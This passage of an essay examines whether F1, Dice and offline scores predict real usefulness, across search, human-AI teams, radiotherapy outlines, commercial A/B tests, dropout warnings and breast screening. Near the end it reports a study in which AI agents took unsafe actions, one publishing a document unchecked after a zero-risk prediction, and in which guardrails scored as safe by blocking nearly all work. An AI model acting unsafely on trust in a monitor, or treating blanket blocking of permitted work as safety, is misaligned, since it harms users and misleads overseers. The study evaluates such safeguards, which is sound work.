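| Highly relevant | 98 seconds | 70 seconds |

A highly relevant first result saved about 20 seconds on average. A marginally relevant one helped less, and its benefit was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Evaluators who sort documents into relevant and irrelevant usually count marginal documents as relevant, so a system can raise its precision, recall and F1 by returning documents that hardly help anyone. F1 would also have risen by the same amount if the extra relevant document had been in tenth place, where many of the students would never have looked.

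The benefit also depended on the searcher. Nineteen of the students accepted more than half of the documents they opened that the official assessors had judged irrelevant. A relevant first result reduced the median time by about three seconds for these students, which was not significant, and by about 15 seconds for the stricter ones. The groups were small and the researchers formed them after the experiment, so the figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that students who accepted more irrelevant documents would benefit less from a relevant first result.

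### People who compensate for poor results

A searcher who gets bad results can try another query. In Turpin and Hersh's experiment, users of the weaker system answered about as many questions as users of the better system but entered three times as many queries, so a researcher who counted only the answers would have missed the difference in effort.

Smith and Kantor studied this kind of compensation in *User Adaptation* (2008). They asked 36 people to find good sources on 12 topics using what looked like Google. For the middle four topics, 12 people still got normal results, another 12 got results that started at Google's 300th, and the last 12 got a mixture that mostly started there too. Nobody told the participants about the change. Precision and recall both fell, so any version of the F-score should have fallen too.

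The groups did not differ significantly in how many good sources they found or how long they took. People with the worst search results entered queries faster. Both groups with poor results also marked a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens, possibly because they read the lists more carefully.

Smith and Kantor conclude that people did as well with the poor systems as with the normal one. Their experiment shows that people adapt, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a considerable loss. Participants found 1.7 good sources per search on average, and the group given the worst search results found an estimated 0.6 fewer than it would have with normal ones. The margin of error was about 0.8, so the true effect could have been anything from a slight gain to the loss of most of the good sources. Bad sources also made up a larger share of those this group chose.

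Smith and Kantor mention another possible explanation for the apparent improvement in attention. People with plenty of good sources may have marked only the best few and moved on, which would make them seem less attentive.

The benefit of better results is easier to see when researchers limit how people can compensate for worse ones. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) used tightly controlled search tasks and interfaces that let people do little except judge results, and found a strong relationship between precision and human performance. People still adapted somewhat, changing how they judged relevance when the precision of the results changed.

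Users of many classifiers can do less to compensate for a poor system than users of a search engine can. A fraud investigator who sees only the flagged payments cannot rephrase a query to find the frauds the classifier missed. Experiments on search may therefore understate how much a better fraud detector or medical classifier would help, particularly if the improvement is in recall.

### Assistants that make different errors

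Experiments on alarms and other automatic aids have generally found that more accurate ones help people more. *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, 2007) combined the results of 20 studies in which people worked with an aid that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. People's performance rose steadily with the aid's reliability. When the aid was less than about 70% reliable, they did worse with it than without it.

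This is fairly good evidence that large improvements in a classifier are useful. But reliability, like accuracy, combines false alarms and misses, so two equally reliable aids can be very different to use.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an assistant that detects meeting requests in emails. Both classified 50% of the emails correctly, but one was designed to avoid false positives and the other to avoid misses. People thought the version with fewer misses was more accurate and were more willing to use it, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the version with fewer false positives.

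This is probably because the two errors took different amounts of work to correct. If the assistant wrongly highlighted an email, the user could ignore the highlight, but if it missed a request, the user had to notice it and set up the meeting by hand.

Ranking the versions by F1 would have predicted this preference. If two classifiers are tested on the same items and make the same number of errors, the one with more true positives has the higher F1. Suppose 10 of 20 emails contain a request and each version makes 10 errors. A version that finds eight requests and raises eight false alarms has an F1 of 0.62, while one that finds two and raises two false alarms has an F1 of 0.29.

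However, as with the two burglar alarms, people might prefer a different version if the response to an alert changed, for instance if the assistant sent invitations without asking. Also, the experiment measured opinions, not whether people with the preferred version missed fewer meetings or spent less time on email.

An earlier experiment, reported in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, 2007), had 32 students steer a moving target on a screen while watching for system failures with the help of an automatic alarm. Their overall performance suffered more when the alarm was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses.

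False alarms made the students less inclined to respond to an alarm and less likely to rely on the system when it was silent. Misses mainly affected how much they trusted the system when it was silent. With equal numbers of errors, F1 would be higher for a system that gives false alarms than for one that misses events, but the system with false alarms is the wrong choice for a person in this situation.

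Checking a highlighted email takes the user very little effort, but responding to a false alarm interrupts a demanding task, so neither experiment shows that one type of error is worse in general.

### When a more accurate model makes a worse team

A person who gets advice from a classifier has to decide when to follow it. The most useful classifier may therefore be one whose errors are easy to anticipate, even if it makes more of them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, for the case where a person either accepts the model's answer or solves the problem alone.

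Suppose a person working alone is right 90% of the time, and the time spent on one case is worth a tenth as much as avoiding one wrong decision. The expected loss from working out a case is then equal to 0.20 wrong decisions, 0.10 from errors and 0.10 from time. The person should therefore accept the model's answer only if it has less than a 20% chance of being wrong.

In a hypothetical comparison, two models classify 200 cases, 100 routine and 100 unusual, and the person can tell which are which. Model X has a 78% chance of being right on each case. Model Y is right on 99% of the routine cases but only 50% of the unusual ones. Half the cases in each group are positive, and each model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, so its F1 equals its accuracy.

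| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the model alone | 0.780 | 0.745 |
| Cases in which the person accepts the answer | 0 | 100 |
| Cases the person works out alone | 200 | 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 180 | 189 |

The person never has a good enough reason to accept model X's answers, so X doesn't help. Model Y has the lower F1, but the person makes more correct decisions with it and does half the work. A model can therefore improve a team by becoming very reliable on some cases, even if it becomes worse on cases the person will check anyway.

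Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected value of the decisions a person and a model make as a team. On real data sets, they found that the most accurate model did not always produce the best team. They calculated these results by assuming that people know when to accept the model's advice. In practice, people often accept bad advice and reject good advice, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

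In an earlier paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found in an experiment with people that making a model more accurate can make the team perform worse. People learn when they can trust a model, and an update can make what they have learned wrong.

For example, suppose an old model is right on all 60 routine cases and 20 of 40 unusual ones. Its user has learned to accept the routine answers and check the others. If the user always gets the unusual cases right, the user and model together make 100 correct decisions out of 100. An update is right on 54 routine cases and 34 unusual ones, which raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 88%. But a user who keeps the old habits will accept six wrong answers on routine cases, and the team will make only 94 correct decisions. The user might eventually notice the new errors and start checking the routine cases too, but that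 would take extra time.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the system, and tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

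This comparison covers different tasks and systems, so it cannot show the effect of improving one particular classifier. It does suggest that once a classifier is better than its users, they will get only part of the benefit of further improvements, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

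## Medical image outlines: the score against correction time and expert ratings

Software that outlines organs on medical scans allows an unusually direct test of the F-score, because researchers can measure how much staff time it saves. Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour so that the treatment plan can limit the radiation those organs receive. They can draw each outline by hand, or let the software draw it and then correct the mistakes.

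The software classifies every pixel of a scan as inside or outside the organ. Researchers score it by comparing its outline with a reference outline, usually drawn by an expert. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is F1 calculated over pixels. True positives are pixels inside both outlines, false positives are pixels inside only the software's outline, and false negatives are pixels inside only the reference outline.

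### Timing the corrections

Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation in radiotherapy*, used scans of 20 lung cancer patients. Two programs outlined each patient's left and right lungs, heart, spinal cord, oesophagus and mediastinum (the space between the lungs). One program adapted outlines from a library of earlier scans, and the other used deep learning. An experienced technician, who knew the work was being timed, corrected the outlines until they were fit for clinical use and also outlined the same organs without the programs. The analysis covered 235 software outlines.

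Outlining all the organs manually took a median of 20 minutes per patient. Correcting the library program's outlines cut this time by a median of 40%, and correcting the deep learning program's cut it by 71%. In the worst case, correcting an outline took about four times as long as drawing it from scratch.

The researchers compared Dice with three other measures. For the Hausdorff distance, they took the largest gap between the two outlines on each slice of the scan and averaged these gaps over the slices. Surface Dice measures the overlap of the boundary lines instead of the areas inside them. Added path length, which Vaassen and colleagues introduced, is the length of the corrected outline that does not coincide with the software's outline. This is roughly how much line the technician had to draw.

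| Measure | Correlation with correction time | Correlation with percentage of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | −0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Surface Dice | −0.69 | 0.57 |
| Added path length | 0.87 | −0.38 |

Added path length accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in correction time, and Dice for about a tenth. But Dice predicted the percentage of time saved slightly better than added path length did.

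This is probably because organs differ in size. Suppose the software gets 100 cm wrong in an outline 1,000 cm long, and 50 cm wrong in one 100 cm long. The first outline needs twice as much redrawing, but the software has saved a much larger share of the work. The 0.87 is probably due in part to large organs having more outline to correct. Within single organs, the correlation between added path length and correction time ranged from 0.44 to 0.88.

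A hospital would probably care most about minutes saved, which neither column measures. Cutting a ten-minute job by 30% saves 3 minutes, while cutting a two-minute job by 80% saves only 1.6.

The correlations in the table also depend on the corrected outlines, which exist only after someone has made the corrections. To predict correction time, a developer has to use separately drawn reference outlines. When Vaassen and colleagues used such outlines, the correlation with correction time was −0.24 for Dice and 0.81 for added path length.

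### Equal Dice, unequal work

In two of the patients, the software's outline of the heart had a Dice score of 94%. The first outline needed 678 cm of new line and the second needed 409 cm. Drawing either heart by hand took about four minutes. Correcting the software's outline saved only 6% of that time for the first patient and 20% for the second.

As a simpler example of how this can happen, suppose an organ appears on one slice as a square with 20 mm sides, and two programs each include an extra 84 mm² in their outlines.

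| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 mm too far out on every side | Bulge 12 mm wide and 7 mm deep on one side |
| Correctly included area | 400 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Wrongly included area | 84 mm² | 84 mm² |
| Dice | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Line to redraw | 80 mm | 12 mm |
| Line to redraw if errors up to 1 mm are acceptable | 0 mm | 10 mm |

A clinician who corrects every error has to redraw all of the first outline but only a short stretch of the second. If the clinician accepts errors of up to 1 mm, only the second outline needs correcting. Added path length distinguishes the two outlines, but it ranks them correctly only if the evaluator knows which errors the clinician will leave uncorrected.

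### Timing studies in other hospitals

In *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations* (2021), Kiser, Barman and colleagues had a medical student correct software outlines of the chest cavity in 329 scans. The median correction time was about 19 minutes. Correction time correlated at 0.69 with added path length and at −0.25 with Dice. All the outlines were of the same part of the body, so differences between large and small organs cannot explain why added path length had the stronger correlation.

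The software was trained on patients without lung cancer, but all the patients in the study had it. Some also had fluid around their lungs, which made the software's outlines worse by every measure. Yet the median correction time for these patients was only about 25 seconds longer, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some errors cover a large area but are quick to fix with a wide digital brush.

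Results from several hospitals were less favourable to added path length. He, Udupa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effort required to manually mend auto-segmentations*, collected correction times for seven structures at three institutions and scaled them to allow for differences in the experts' speed. Across structures, the correlation with correction time ranged from −0.42 to 0.12 for Dice and from 0.08 to 0.55 for added path length. For the spinal cord in the neck, Dice had a correlation of −0.72 at one institution and 0.12 at another. Added path length had a correlation of −0.45 at one of them, meaning that outlines with more line to redraw tended to take less time to correct.

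The institutions used different editing tools and had different standards for an acceptable outline, so a measure that works in one hospital may not work in another. He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict correction time from the scan and the software's outline, without a reference outline. Its average error was smaller than that of simple predictions from any of the five measures they tested, although the improvement was slight for some structures.

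The best result for Dice comes from a London hospital trust. In an abstract in the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), Markou, Butterworth and colleagues report on software that outlines organs in the pelvis. Averaged over the organs, Dice had a correlation of 0.70 with clinicians' quality scores and −0.55 with correction time, both stronger than the correlations for added path length. For the bowel, however, none of the measures had more than a weak correlation with quality or correction time.

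The wide range in the quality of the outlines may explain part of this success. For the sigmoid colon, the last bend of the large intestine, Dice ranged from 0.44 to 1.00 and correlated with quality at 0.81. As with the translation metrics, it is easier to separate terrible from excellent output than to rank good systems. In Kiser and colleagues' study, by contrast, half of the Dice scores fell within a band only 0.04 wide.

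### What doctors think of the outlines

Many researchers also ask specialists how good the outlines are. In *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?* (2021), Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues asked 15 radiologists to rate outlines of brain tumours from one to six stars. The radiologists saw four outlines from three angles for each of 25 patients, and did not know which ones software had drawn.

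| Source of the outline | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Combination of seven programs | 4.79 |
| Best single program | 4.71 |
| Human reference | 4.47 |
| Randomly chosen program | 4.04 |

Dice and the other measures correlated only weakly to moderately with the ratings, and some less common measures correlated more strongly than Dice. The correlations were especially low for the enhancing tumour, the part whose growth doctors use to judge whether the disease is progressing. A second experiment, in which eight radiologists rated outlines of brain tissue on ultrasound images, also found low correlations.

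The ratings show a problem with the reference outlines as well as with the formula. A program that copied the human outlines perfectly would have a Dice score of 1, but radiologists would on average rate it below the best software. Kofler and colleagues suggest that human annotators make random tracing errors, which software can average out when it learns from many examples.

They acknowledge that their sample contained few poor outlines, and expect a wider range of quality would have produced higher correlations. They also trained software on combinations of measures chosen to predict the ratings. Three senior radiologists could hardly tell the results from those of the standard training method, which already included Dice.

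Disagreement among experts limits how well any measure can predict their ratings. Hoebel, Bridge and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-centered Evaluation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, found that experts differed widely in how they rated tumour outlines. But this disagreement cannot fully explain Dice's weak correlation of 0.23 with the average rating, because the Hausdorff distance correlated at 0.51 with the same ratings.

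The consequences of an error also affect the ratings. *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 patients with head and neck cancer. Oncologists scored software outlines of 14 organs from 1 (likely to need more than five minutes of correction) to 5 (usable as they were). The correlation between Dice and this score within each organ ranged from −0.09 to 0.39 and was statistically significant for only two organs after allowing for the number of tests.

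Dice was better at identifying which organs were difficult for the software. Across the 14 organs, the published average Dice scores correlate with the average usability scores at about 0.67. But the jawbone, which had the lowest average Dice (0.41), had a slightly higher usability score (3.58) than the brainstem (3.46), which had a Dice of 0.87. The software often left out the upper part of the jaw near the joint, but the oncologists changed little when they corrected the jaw outlines. The brainstem is sensitive to radiation, so they wanted a precise outline there.

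Outlines with a high Dice can also have serious omissions. In another ESTRO abstract, Siegbahn and colleagues report an average Dice of 0.86 for outlines of the region to irradiate in ten patients with rectal cancer. Reviewers still judged that the outlines needed major revisions, and coverage was poor for some groups of lymph nodes. The software had been trained on outlines that followed different guidelines from the hospital's.

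Researchers have tried to find measures that better match what clinicians notice. Zyryanova and colleagues, also in the ESTRO book, calculate Dice in each small neighbourhood along the boundary and count the neighbourhoods with almost no overlap. In 23 patients with cancer of the oesophagus, this count agreed better with clinicians' scores than ordinary Dice did. Gooding, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of autocontouring in clinical practice*, asked observers to guess whether a person or a program had drawn each outline. The rate of wrong guesses corresponded better to the time saved than the geometric measures did.

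### Small and thin structures

Dice depends on the size and shape of the outlined structure as well as on how far the software's outline is from the right place. In the following example, the software gets the shape exactly right but places it one pixel to the side.

| Structure | Pixels in the structure | Pixels that overlap | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ, 30 by 30 pixels | 900 | 870 | 0.967 |
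| Small tumour, 3 by 3 pixels | 9 | 6 | 0.667 |
| Blood vessel, 100 pixels long and 2 wide | 200 | 100 | 0.500 |

If software outlines vessels and organs with the same one-pixel error, Dice would make it look much worse at outlining vessels. A Dice score averaged over patients can mislead in the same way if some have much smaller tumours than others.

Calculating one score from the pooled pixels of several tumours creates the opposite problem. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and nine of ten pixels each. A program that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the other nine has a Dice of 0.957, because it missed only 90 of the 1,090 tumour pixels. That result would be useless to a doctor who needs to know how many tumours there are.

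Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, warn against using Dice for very small structures and against treating a task of finding objects as one of outlining them. A large international group of experts developed the recommendations over several rounds of consultation. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024), collects known problems with common measures.

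Their method starts with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task. It records whether the boundary, volume or centre of a structure matters most, how large the structure is compared with a pixel, and whether some images may contain nothing to find. A decision tree then uses this description to select suitable measures. A team that wants to find every small tumour would choose different measures from one that wants to save time outlining the liver. The advice is sensible, but agreement among experts does not show that the selected measures predict usefulness in practice. That still requires studies like Vaassen and colleagues'.

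### From the outline to the treatment

Correction time can make bad software look useful, because a clinician who overlooks an error spends no time correcting it. Chen and colleagues found that it took 11.2 minutes per patient to correct the software's outlines, compared with 21.8 minutes to draw them by hand. They warn that clinicians may accept a ready-made outline that looks good enough instead of examining it carefully. Some of the time saved could therefore come from less thorough checking.

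An error matters to the patient if it changes how much radiation reaches the tumour or a healthy organ. Chen and colleagues note that a small error near the brainstem can be dangerous where the dose changes sharply over a short distance, while a larger error far from the beam may be harmless. They did not calculate doses, so we can't tell from their study whether the faster method was equally safe. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* notes that research on the efficiency of such software has mostly measured time per task, not survival or quality of life.

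Expert ratings do not solve this problem, because doctors can misjudge how an error affects the dose. The project page *Theme Correction* describes studies by Kamath and colleagues (2024) and Willmann and colleagues (2025) in which radiation oncologists struggled to tell by eye which changes to an outline would alter the dose significantly. Deep learning models that predicted the dose did better. A more direct test would calculate the dose to each organ twice for the same treatment plan, using the software's outline and then the expert's.

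## Systems in service: whether a higher offline score brought better results

A company with millions of customers can test a classifier more rigorously than a hospital can with 20 patients. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns visitors to the old model or the new one and compares what the two groups do. A large difference in results must come from the change of model, but not necessarily from the new model's higher offline score (its score on stored, labelled data). The new model may also be slower or make errors that bother people more. To learn whether the offline score predicts results, a company has to compare many pairs of models.

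### Booking.com's models

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, compared models' offline scores with their results in service at the travel site Booking.com. The site used roughly 150 models for tasks such as predicting whether a visitor was planning a family trip and choosing which reviews to show. Every type of model had brought the company commercial value.

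The researchers looked at 23 randomised tests that compared a new model with one already shown to be effective. They measured classifiers' offline performance by AUC-ROC, and rankers' by how near the top of the list the right item appeared. The outcome was a business measure such as conversion, the share of visitors who book. The correlation between the offline gain and the business gain was −0.1.

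With 23 pairs, the 90% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong link is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Random variation in the measured business gains would also pull the correlation towards zero. Since every new model replaced one that already worked, the data leave out the gain from introducing a first model, which is often the largest.

Among their explanations, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a product may be saturated, so that no model, however accurate, can increase bookings. Gains also become harder to detect as models improve, because the old and new models disagree less often. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives an example in which the old model is right for 80% of customers. The new one corrects half of the old one's mistakes but makes new mistakes for 5% of customers. Accuracy rises to 85%, but only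 15% of customers get a different answer. A test that counts everybody needs nearly seven times as many visitors as one that counts only those 15%. Booking.com counted only the customers for whom the models differed, but some real gains may still have been too small to measure.

Another explanation is Goodhart's law. One model, trained to get clicks, learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked to compare them, but had too many similar options to choose from and booked less.

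Accurate predictions can also unsettle people. PhocusWire reports an experiment in which a site showed business travellers the room it expected them to pick. The prediction was right 75% of the time, but the person who ran the test said that people hated it more than anything in some 250 other experiments. A second group waited through the same calculation without seeing the result, so the researchers could separate the effect of the delay from the effect of seeing the prediction.

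A more accurate model could also lose bookings if it takes longer to run. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. Waiting time is one of the items on Cleverdon's list that the F-score leaves out.

Bookings are only indirect evidence of usefulness. A booking shows that a visitor preferred the offer to leaving, but the visitor may regret it later. Booking.com also tracked cancellations and customer service requests, which are closer to the customer's interests. According to *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024), the rental site Airbnb counts guests who book and do not cancel during the experiment, and it releases a new search model to everyone only if that number rises significantly.

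More activity on a site can also leave its users no better off overall. *OptiCover* (2026) describes Airbnb's tests of software that chooses cover photos by their predicted number of clicks. On a part of the site where visitors were closer to booking, the extra engagement mostly moved bookings from some listings to others.

Developers still treat offline gains as a sign that bookings will rise. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) scores its classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve and takes their large lead over the existing method as evidence of significant potential for more bookings. Booking.com's experience suggests that such a lead justifies a live test but does not reliably predict its result.

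### Offline gains that carried over

The best evidence that offline scores can predict results comes from Amazon. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of search rankers on billions of live queries. They checked which offline metrics, calculated on about two million stored queries, were higher for the ranker that led to more purchases. The table covers four of their 36 metrics, each calculated on the first ten products in the list. NDCG gives more credit to relevant products near the top.

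| Metric | What made a product relevant | Pairs ordered correctly, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten that are relevant | A customer bought it | 105 |
| NDCG | A customer bought it | 107 |
| Average relevance of the ten | Its estimated probability of purchase | 83 |
| NDCG | Its estimated probability of purchase | 83 |

The choice of label mattered far more than the choice of formula. The metric in the first row is precision. If both rankers always returned ten products, precision puts the two rankers in each pair in the same order as F1 computed from the summed counts. These results are therefore unusually direct evidence that a higher F1 can go with more purchases.

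Wang and colleagues merged the two rankers' products into one list and counted which ranker's products people bought, rather than assigning customers to different rankers. This method is very sensitive because each customer sees both rankers' products. But a ranker can come out ahead by taking sales from the other, so the result does not show that customers bought more in total or were happier with what they bought.

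Amazon used purchases as both the offline labels and the live outcome. Many of Booking.com's models predicted outcomes less directly tied to a booking, such as whether a traveller's dates were flexible, which may be why their scores were less informative. Another difference is that Wang and colleagues checked only which ranker was better, while Bernardi and colleagues compared the sizes of the gains.

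In a smaller example, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used stored visits to a news site to estimate how often readers would click on the articles that each of three algorithms chose. In live traffic, the site's business rules changed the click rates by a factor that varied from day to day but was about the same for all three algorithms, so they ranked in the same order as they had offline. The offline score again estimated the same quantity that the live test measured.

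Company histories are weaker evidence. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) plots the offline gains of successive search models next to their gains in bookings. It reports that the first neural network to go live brought no more bookings than the model it replaced. But a company that launches only the models that pass a live test will have few failures in its launch history, even if many models with higher offline scores failed the test.

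### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, family income and school size. School counsellors used the resulting risk labels to decide which new students to look at first.

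In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared the labels of about 215,000 eighth-grade students with what later happened to those students.

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| Low | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The scores had an AUC-ROC of 0.80, so they ranked students fairly well. If the positive class is students who do not graduate on time, the published figures imply an F1 between 0.3 and 0.4 for the high-risk label.

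These figures may understate how accurate the warnings were, because schools could act on them. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged students would fail to graduate without help, and the school helps 10 of them graduate. Those 10 now count as false positives, and precision falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The same warning system can therefore have a lower F1 when schools act on its warnings effectively than when they ignore them.

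Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to estimate how the high-risk label from DEWS affected graduation. DEWS gave the label to students whose estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%. Students just above and just below that cutoff should be nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there measures the label's effect. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results on each side, using only students within one point of the cutoff, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

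Getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in that comparison, and the data are also consistent with no effect.

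The method isolates the effect of the label only for students near the cutoff, not for those at highest risk. It also does not compare DEWS with a less accurate system.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, about half of which introduced an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced failed courses in the same trial. One year is too short to measure the effect on graduation. The trial compared schools with and without a system, so it cannot show what a more accurate system would have added.

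A correct flag helps only if it leads someone to take effective action they would not have taken anyway. Suppose a system correctly flags 100 students who would otherwise not graduate, and teachers already know about 60 of them. The school gives extra help to half of the other 40, and the help works for one in four, so five extra students graduate. If a better classifier correctly flags 120 and the proportions stay the same, six extra students graduate instead of five. If the school keeps the old classifier but finds help that works for half of the students who get it, ten extra students graduate.

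Wisconsin's department recommended looking at high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools got no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. We therefore can't tell whether the help failed or never arrived. The label could also do harm. A former student quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) said that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

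Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, students' individual records added little to the prediction. They show that choosing students by school and district alone would have raised graduation by at least as much as DEWS did, even though predictions made that way are slightly less accurate. They assume that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If some kinds of help work only for particular students, individual scores could be more useful. No state has tested the two approaches against each other.

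### Measuring benefit directly in breast screening

A trial can also measure what patients and staff gain, without using the score. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with software support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also supported the radiologists' decisions.

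Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table also includes earlier results from the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. The rates of interval cancers, which doctors find between two screenings, follow from the figures in the first two rows.

| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
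| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women wrongly recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

A higher detection rate alone does not prove a benefit, because some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the patient. If the extra cancers found were dangerous, fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, should appear later. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show only that the rate was no worse.

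If we treat each way of reading scans as a classifier, F1 is about 0.44 with the software and 0.37 without it. Any sensible metric would also rank the procedure with the software higher. F1 does not measure the reduction in workload, which may matter most where radiologists are scarce.

Studies without random assignment also found improvements. One reported 17% more cancers detected, 32% fewer false positives and 34% less reading. In such studies, though, the women or the radiologists may also have differed between the groups.

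MASAI tested a whole procedure, so its results do not show that software with a higher score would find more cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives a reason to doubt that it would. On stored scans, a newer version of a commercial model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. An evaluator who counted only the cancers found at screening would see a clear gain in recall, but the new version was no better at spotting the cancers that radiologists had missed, where software could help patients most.

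A good offline result may also depend on a threshold that does not suit the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's software had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 stored mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. When researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the threshold needed recalibrating because the new scans differed from the stored ones.

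### Warnings for AI agents

AI agents are language models that take actions, such as sending files or operating software. Some guardrails for agents predict whether a proposed action will lead to harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions help in simulated office and household tasks. Four agents worked without predictions, with a prediction tool they could consult, or with a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be unsafe.

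In the office tasks, blocking raised all four agents' safety scores, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but lowered task completion for three of them. In the household tasks, only one agent had a higher share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe with blocking. Optional advice had mixed effects on safety. Agents usually changed their next action after consulting the tool, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most a fifth of the recorded cases. In one case, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without further checks.

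Zhao and colleagues also scored the predictions on recorded runs. Because most actions were safe, models with fairly high accuracy often still missed many risky ones. Recall tended to be lower for actions further in the future.

They then changed the guardrail's feedback to see how much its content mattered. These are the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office tasks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion |
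|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. The result with unrelated text supports this only weakly, because the text changed the guardrail's explanation but not which actions it classed as risky. Reversing the predictions did change which actions were classed as risky, but the agent then completed hardly any work. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail can get a good safety score even if it makes the agent useless.

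The last row is the study's closest test of whether better predictions make an agent safer. Trying an action in a copy of the environment shows its immediate result without guesswork, yet the agent was no safer than with ordinary predictions. This may be partly because an action can be harmless at first and cause trouble several steps later. Small differences in the table may also be noise, since this agent without a guardrail had safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of results.

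### False alarms in TWGuard

Guardrails that check only users' requests have a simpler job. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted an existing guardrail, Llama Guard, to the way people write in Taiwan. The researchers, who work for the telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom, report the false-positive rate as well as F1 because, in their experience of running guardrails, false alarms can substantially annoy users and raise maintenance costs.

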